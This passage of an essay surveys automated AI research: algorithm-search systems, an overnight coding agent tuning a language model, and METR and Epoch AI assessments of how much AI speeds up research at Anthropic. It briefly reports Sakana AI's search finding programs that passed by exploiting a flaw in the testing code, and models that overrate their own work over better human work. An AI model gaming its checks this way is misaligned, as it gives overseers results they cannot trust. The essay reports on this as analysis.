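All these calculations treat compute and labour as separate purchases, which they were in 1998. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a laboratory now has to divide its compute between running experiments and running the systems that design and program them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, but the company was clearly using compute to supply labour.

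If AI systems could perform every part of a researcher's job, halving the price of chips would let a laboratory double both its experiments and its AI researchers. Research effort in the formula would then double, whatever the value of r, and a fixed human staff would no longer limit it. Moravec's assumption that researchers are not the limit would be true because computers would be doing the researchers' work.

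The benefit of AI labour is much smaller while some tasks still need people. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort at most sixfold if AI systems can do half the tasks. If they can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold, provided the laboratory also has the chips to test their ideas.

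## Computers that search for new algorithms

AI researchers now use computers to do part of their own work. In 1976 Moravec expected good systems to come sooner this way, "because more of the labor has been done by machines". Taken literally, his claim means that computers can propose new programs as well as test them, so a laboratory that buys more computing also gets more ideas for programs.

### The search loop

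Most automated searches for algorithms repeat the same few steps.

1. Start with a program, which may be empty.
2. Change it slightly to make a variant.
3. Run the variant on some test problems.
4. Give the variant a score.
5. Keep the variant if it beats the current best, discard it otherwise, and return to step 2.

The compute a search needs is roughly the number of variants multiplied by the compute used to test each one. A developer can reduce it by proposing better variants, so that fewer need testing, or by using smaller tests. For example, if a search tests 1,000 variants, each with 1% of the compute of a full-sized run, and then retests the best ten at full size, it uses as much compute as 20 full-sized runs instead of 1,000. This works only if the good variants rank near the top in the small tests.

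The reliability of the score matters just as much. Two training runs of the same program usually end with slightly different scores because training involves random choices. If this variation is three times as large as the improvement a variant brings, a researcher needs about 140 runs each of the old and new programs to detect the improvement reliably. Testing many variants also makes it more likely that the top scorer was just lucky. The best of 1,000 variants that are no better than the original will, on average, beat it by a little over three times the usual variation between runs, so researchers need to test the winner again.

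A search can also find programs that score well without doing the job. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its automated system had made some GPU programs 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found a flaw in the testing code that had let some of these programs avoid the check for correct answers, and Sakana AI acknowledged the mistake. A faster computer makes this problem worse because it tries more programs and is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw.

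### Starting from simple arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google wanted to know how much a search could discover with very little help. Their *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs with three parts, which were meant to set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from each example. The search could fill these parts with about 65 basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. They deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

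The search kept a population of programs. At each step it took a small random sample, copied the best program in the sample, and changed the copy by adding, removing or altering an instruction. It then removed the oldest program from the population. The test problems were small image-recognition tasks, such as telling apart pictures of two kinds of objects.

The search rediscovered linear models, then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. It then found several later techniques, including averaging the weights over the course of training and adding noise to the input. When the researchers gave it very few training examples, it produced something like dropout. The best program classified 84.1% of new images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer network designed by people. It also beat that network on three other sets of images.

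The search went through roughly a trillion candidate programs. Good programs are extremely rare when a search starts from arithmetic, and for some simple tasks only about one candidate in 10^12 worked. The researchers found that keeping the best programs could make the search tens of thousands of times faster than picking programs at random. Each test was tiny, so one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. At that rate, a trillion candidates would take one core between 3 and 16 years, or a thousand cores a few days.

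*AutoML-Zero* is good evidence for Moravec's basic claim that trial and error can lead to learning programs. But after a trillion trials, the search had got only about as far as people already had, on problems far smaller than those involving ordinary-sized photographs. If each test had taken one second instead of a fraction of a millisecond, the same search would have needed more than 30,000 years on one core. Besides supplying the operations, people had divided the program into setting up, predicting and learning, which is already a theory of what a learning program looks like.

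### Better parts for neural networks

Later searches started from programs that already worked. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues at Google, 2021), for example, began with an ordinary transformer written as a list of basic operations. The search improved it mostly through two changes, one of which was to square the output of each ReLU. At 500 million weights, the improved transformer needed about a quarter as much compute as the original version of a standard design. The gain grew with scale in the researchers' experiments, whereas the Evolved Transformer, which came from an earlier search, had lost its lead in larger models.

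Chen, Liang and colleagues applied the method to optimizers in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They started from AdamW, the optimizer that most developers used, and spent about 3,000 TPU-days on the search (TPUs are Google's AI chips). Because variants that did well on small problems often did badly on larger ones, they retested the winners on progressively larger models. They also simplified the result by hand. The final optimizer, Lion, moves every weight by the same amount and uses past errors only to choose the direction. It needs less memory than AdamW and cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five. But the advantage of newer optimizers tends to shrink as language models grow, and most developers of large language models did not switch to Lion.

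Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature, searched for a way to learn from reward. Many copies of a game-playing neural network learned different games at once. A second neural network replaced the usual hand-written learning rule. It took each copy's predictions, actions and rewards as input and calculated what the copy should have predicted. Since both networks consist of adjustable numbers, the researchers could calculate how a small change in the learning rule would affect later scores. They could therefore use each round of play to work out which way to change the rule, and needed far fewer trials than a search by random mutation.

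They developed the rule on 57 Atari video games, using 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. This required about 600 million steps of play per game, the equivalent of three ordinary experiments on all 57 games. The rule then outperformed the best rules designed by people, including MuZero's, one of DeepMind's strongest game-playing programs. It also worked well on unfamiliar games and with networks of different sizes. A version developed on 103 games and other simulated environments did even better on unfamiliar ones.

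This is the strongest case so far of a computer finding something that people had not thought of. The researchers gave the game-playing program two sets of outputs with no assigned meaning, and the learning rule used them. Some of these outputs changed shortly before large rewards, which the usual predictions did not capture as well. People still chose the form of the network, kept some familiar predictions in it, and supplied the games. Games are also ideal for this kind of search because they have scores. The experiment does not show how well the rule would train a language model, whose developers often struggle to define a good answer.

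### Language models as a source of variants

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that are much more likely to run and that borrow known techniques. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used language models this way in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system. The user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. Language models then receive some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and write new variants.

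*AlphaEvolve* needed thousands of variants, whereas an earlier DeepMind system had needed millions. Each variant could therefore be tested for longer, sometimes for hours on AI chips. The results got worse when the researchers removed the store of past programs or used only a small language model, so both the search and the quality of the proposals mattered.

The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On a collection of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also made a basic operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. That gain applied to a full-sized model from the start because the new code does the same arithmetic in less time, regardless of how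 the model learns.

A 1% gain is much smaller than the transformer's, but the search used little computing power compared with the training it sped up. The example also shows that computers can already supply most of the ideas when the results are easy to check. Anyone can check a multiplication method exactly, and can compare two programs that give the same answer by timing them. A change that affects what a model learns is harder to test because it needs a training run, whose result is noisy and may not hold for larger models.

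### Agents that run training experiments

An AI agent can do more of the job by editing the training program, starting the run, reading the result and deciding what to try next. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) compared early agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast, and with two hours per task the best ones scored four times as high as the people. But when both had 32 hours in total, the people scored twice as high, because the agents' extra trials did not make up for learning less from each one.

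By March 2026, agents had improved enough that Karpathy, who had earlier rerun LeCun's 1989 digit network, could leave one working unattended. He published a small program called "autoresearch" in which an agent edits the code that trains a language model. Each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU, so the agent can do about 100 overnight. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the model's error on unseen text and otherwise undoes it.

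Karpathy used the method on nanochat, a small language model whose training he had already spent a long time tuning by hand. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes on 12-layer networks and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then tried those changes on 24-layer networks, which have about eight times as many weights in their main part, and reported that all of them still worked and that their benefits added up. Together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 on eight H100s by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

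At $2 an hour for each chip, that saves about $3.50 per training run. If the search used one H100 for two days, it cost nearly $100 and would pay for itself after 27 runs. The same percentage saving on a $100 million training run would be worth $11 million, so the value of such a search depends almost entirely on whether its results carry over to much larger models. It is encouraging that they carried over to a model eight times larger, but a $100 million run would train a model far larger than that.

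The changes were modest. The agent found that Karpathy had left out a multiplier in one part of the network, that some optimizer settings were poor, and that another part of the network needed a penalty to prevent overfitting. Karpathy did not consider this groundbreaking research, but he had done this sort of work by hand for two decades and had missed these improvements.

The table compares three of these searches, which differed greatly in how much people supplied at the start.

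| Search | Starting point | Source of variants | Variants tried | Time for one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | empty program | random changes | about a trillion | less than a millisecond |
| AlphaEvolve | working program | language models | thousands | up to hours |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | carefully tuned program | coding agent | about 700 | a few minutes |

The number of variants fell by a factor of about a billion between the first and last rows. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the saving must come from what people had already discovered. Karpathy's agent did not have to invent backpropagation. The code it worked on already included the squared ReLU from *Primer*, so it was improving on the result of an earlier automated search. Better proposals can therefore save far more than cheaper chips, and they also make each chip more useful.

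### Anthropic's research speeds up

These searches are small and public, but leading companies keep most of theirs secret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got a rare inside view for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

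The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' are.

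METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and it suggests the findings are valuable, but outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it.

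Some people who follow the field closely had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in the spring of 2026, followed by progress at the old rate, though the unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

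### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the pace of researchers' work, and by a considerable margin. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve both because developers find better methods (contribution s) and because they use more training compute (contribution c). To double the total, s + c, without faster growth in training compute, better methods have to contribute 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If c is between half of s and equal to it, researchers must find improvements 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

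Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, and extra labour can always partly make up for limited compute, doubling discoveries takes 4 times as much labour and tripling them takes 9 times as much. If a moderate shortage of compute limits what extra labour can achieve, the range is about 4.5 to 12 times. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

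That is a lot to infer from a benchmark index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Better models since then could explain why Cotra's figure is higher. Researchers may also have had a smaller boost from AI and more help from something else.

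In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks much of the company's faster progress came from compute for experiments, which is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so the company has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave AI labour with about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

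Anthropic's rising spending on R&D compute fits this account. But its compute had been growing rapidly for years, and steady growth would not make progress speed up. Tadepalli's explanation works only if growth in research compute accelerated too, which is hard to check from outside. If it did, the episode is better evidence for the experimentation reply than METR's own account, because the researchers moved faster partly by running more experiments. The two causes are hard to separate, because the AI help made the extra experiments worth running.

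People remained in charge of the most important discoveries. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Much of the gain so far apparently comes from carrying out researchers' decisions faster.

### Finding ideas or refining them

Epoch AI's tests help explain what the models lack. Benchmarks usually have clear answers, so Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. The best,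 Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. No model met the standard for employees on any task.

In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. These faults affect different steps of the search loop. A model that reuses ideas proposes too narrow a range of variants, one that settles for its first attempt stops too soon, and one that overrates its own work can't be trusted to score the results. More compute easily fixes the early stopping, because a simple program can make the model try 700 times, as Karpathy's did. It helps much less with the narrow range of variants and the unreliable scoring.

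This also makes the findings of METR and Epoch AI easier to reconcile. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a program can usually rank the answers, while Epoch AI's tasks require someone to decide what a good answer is. AI research contains both kinds of work. Lowering a given model's error is well specified, but choosing which model to build or noticing that everyone is measuring the wrong thing is not. Epoch AI's own work is mostly analysis and writing, so its results may understate how well models do in a laboratory with many automatic tests.

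The software sceptics could accept nearly all of these results, because they think the computers are refining ideas that people supplied through the training program, the scoring function and the millions of pages from which language models learned. They are right about Karpathy's agent and most of *AlphaEvolve*'s work on Gemini. Their objection is less convincing for the rule that Oh and colleagues found, which used predictions that nobody had designed, and for the method with 48 multiplications, which mathematicians had failed to find in 56 years.

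Few human researchers come up with an idea as good as the transformer. The 1989 digit network improved through small changes such as dropout, and most of the software progress that Grace measured also came in small steps. If computers can take such steps more cheaply than people, they can do a large part of what AI researchers have always done, even if they don't produce another idea that good.

The transformer is still the hard case for automated search because it accounts for so much of the measured progress in language models. A search that makes one small change at a time and discards whatever scores worse might never get from an LSTM to a transformer, since a half-finished transformer would probably work worse than either. A person or a model has to propose the whole design before a computer can test it.
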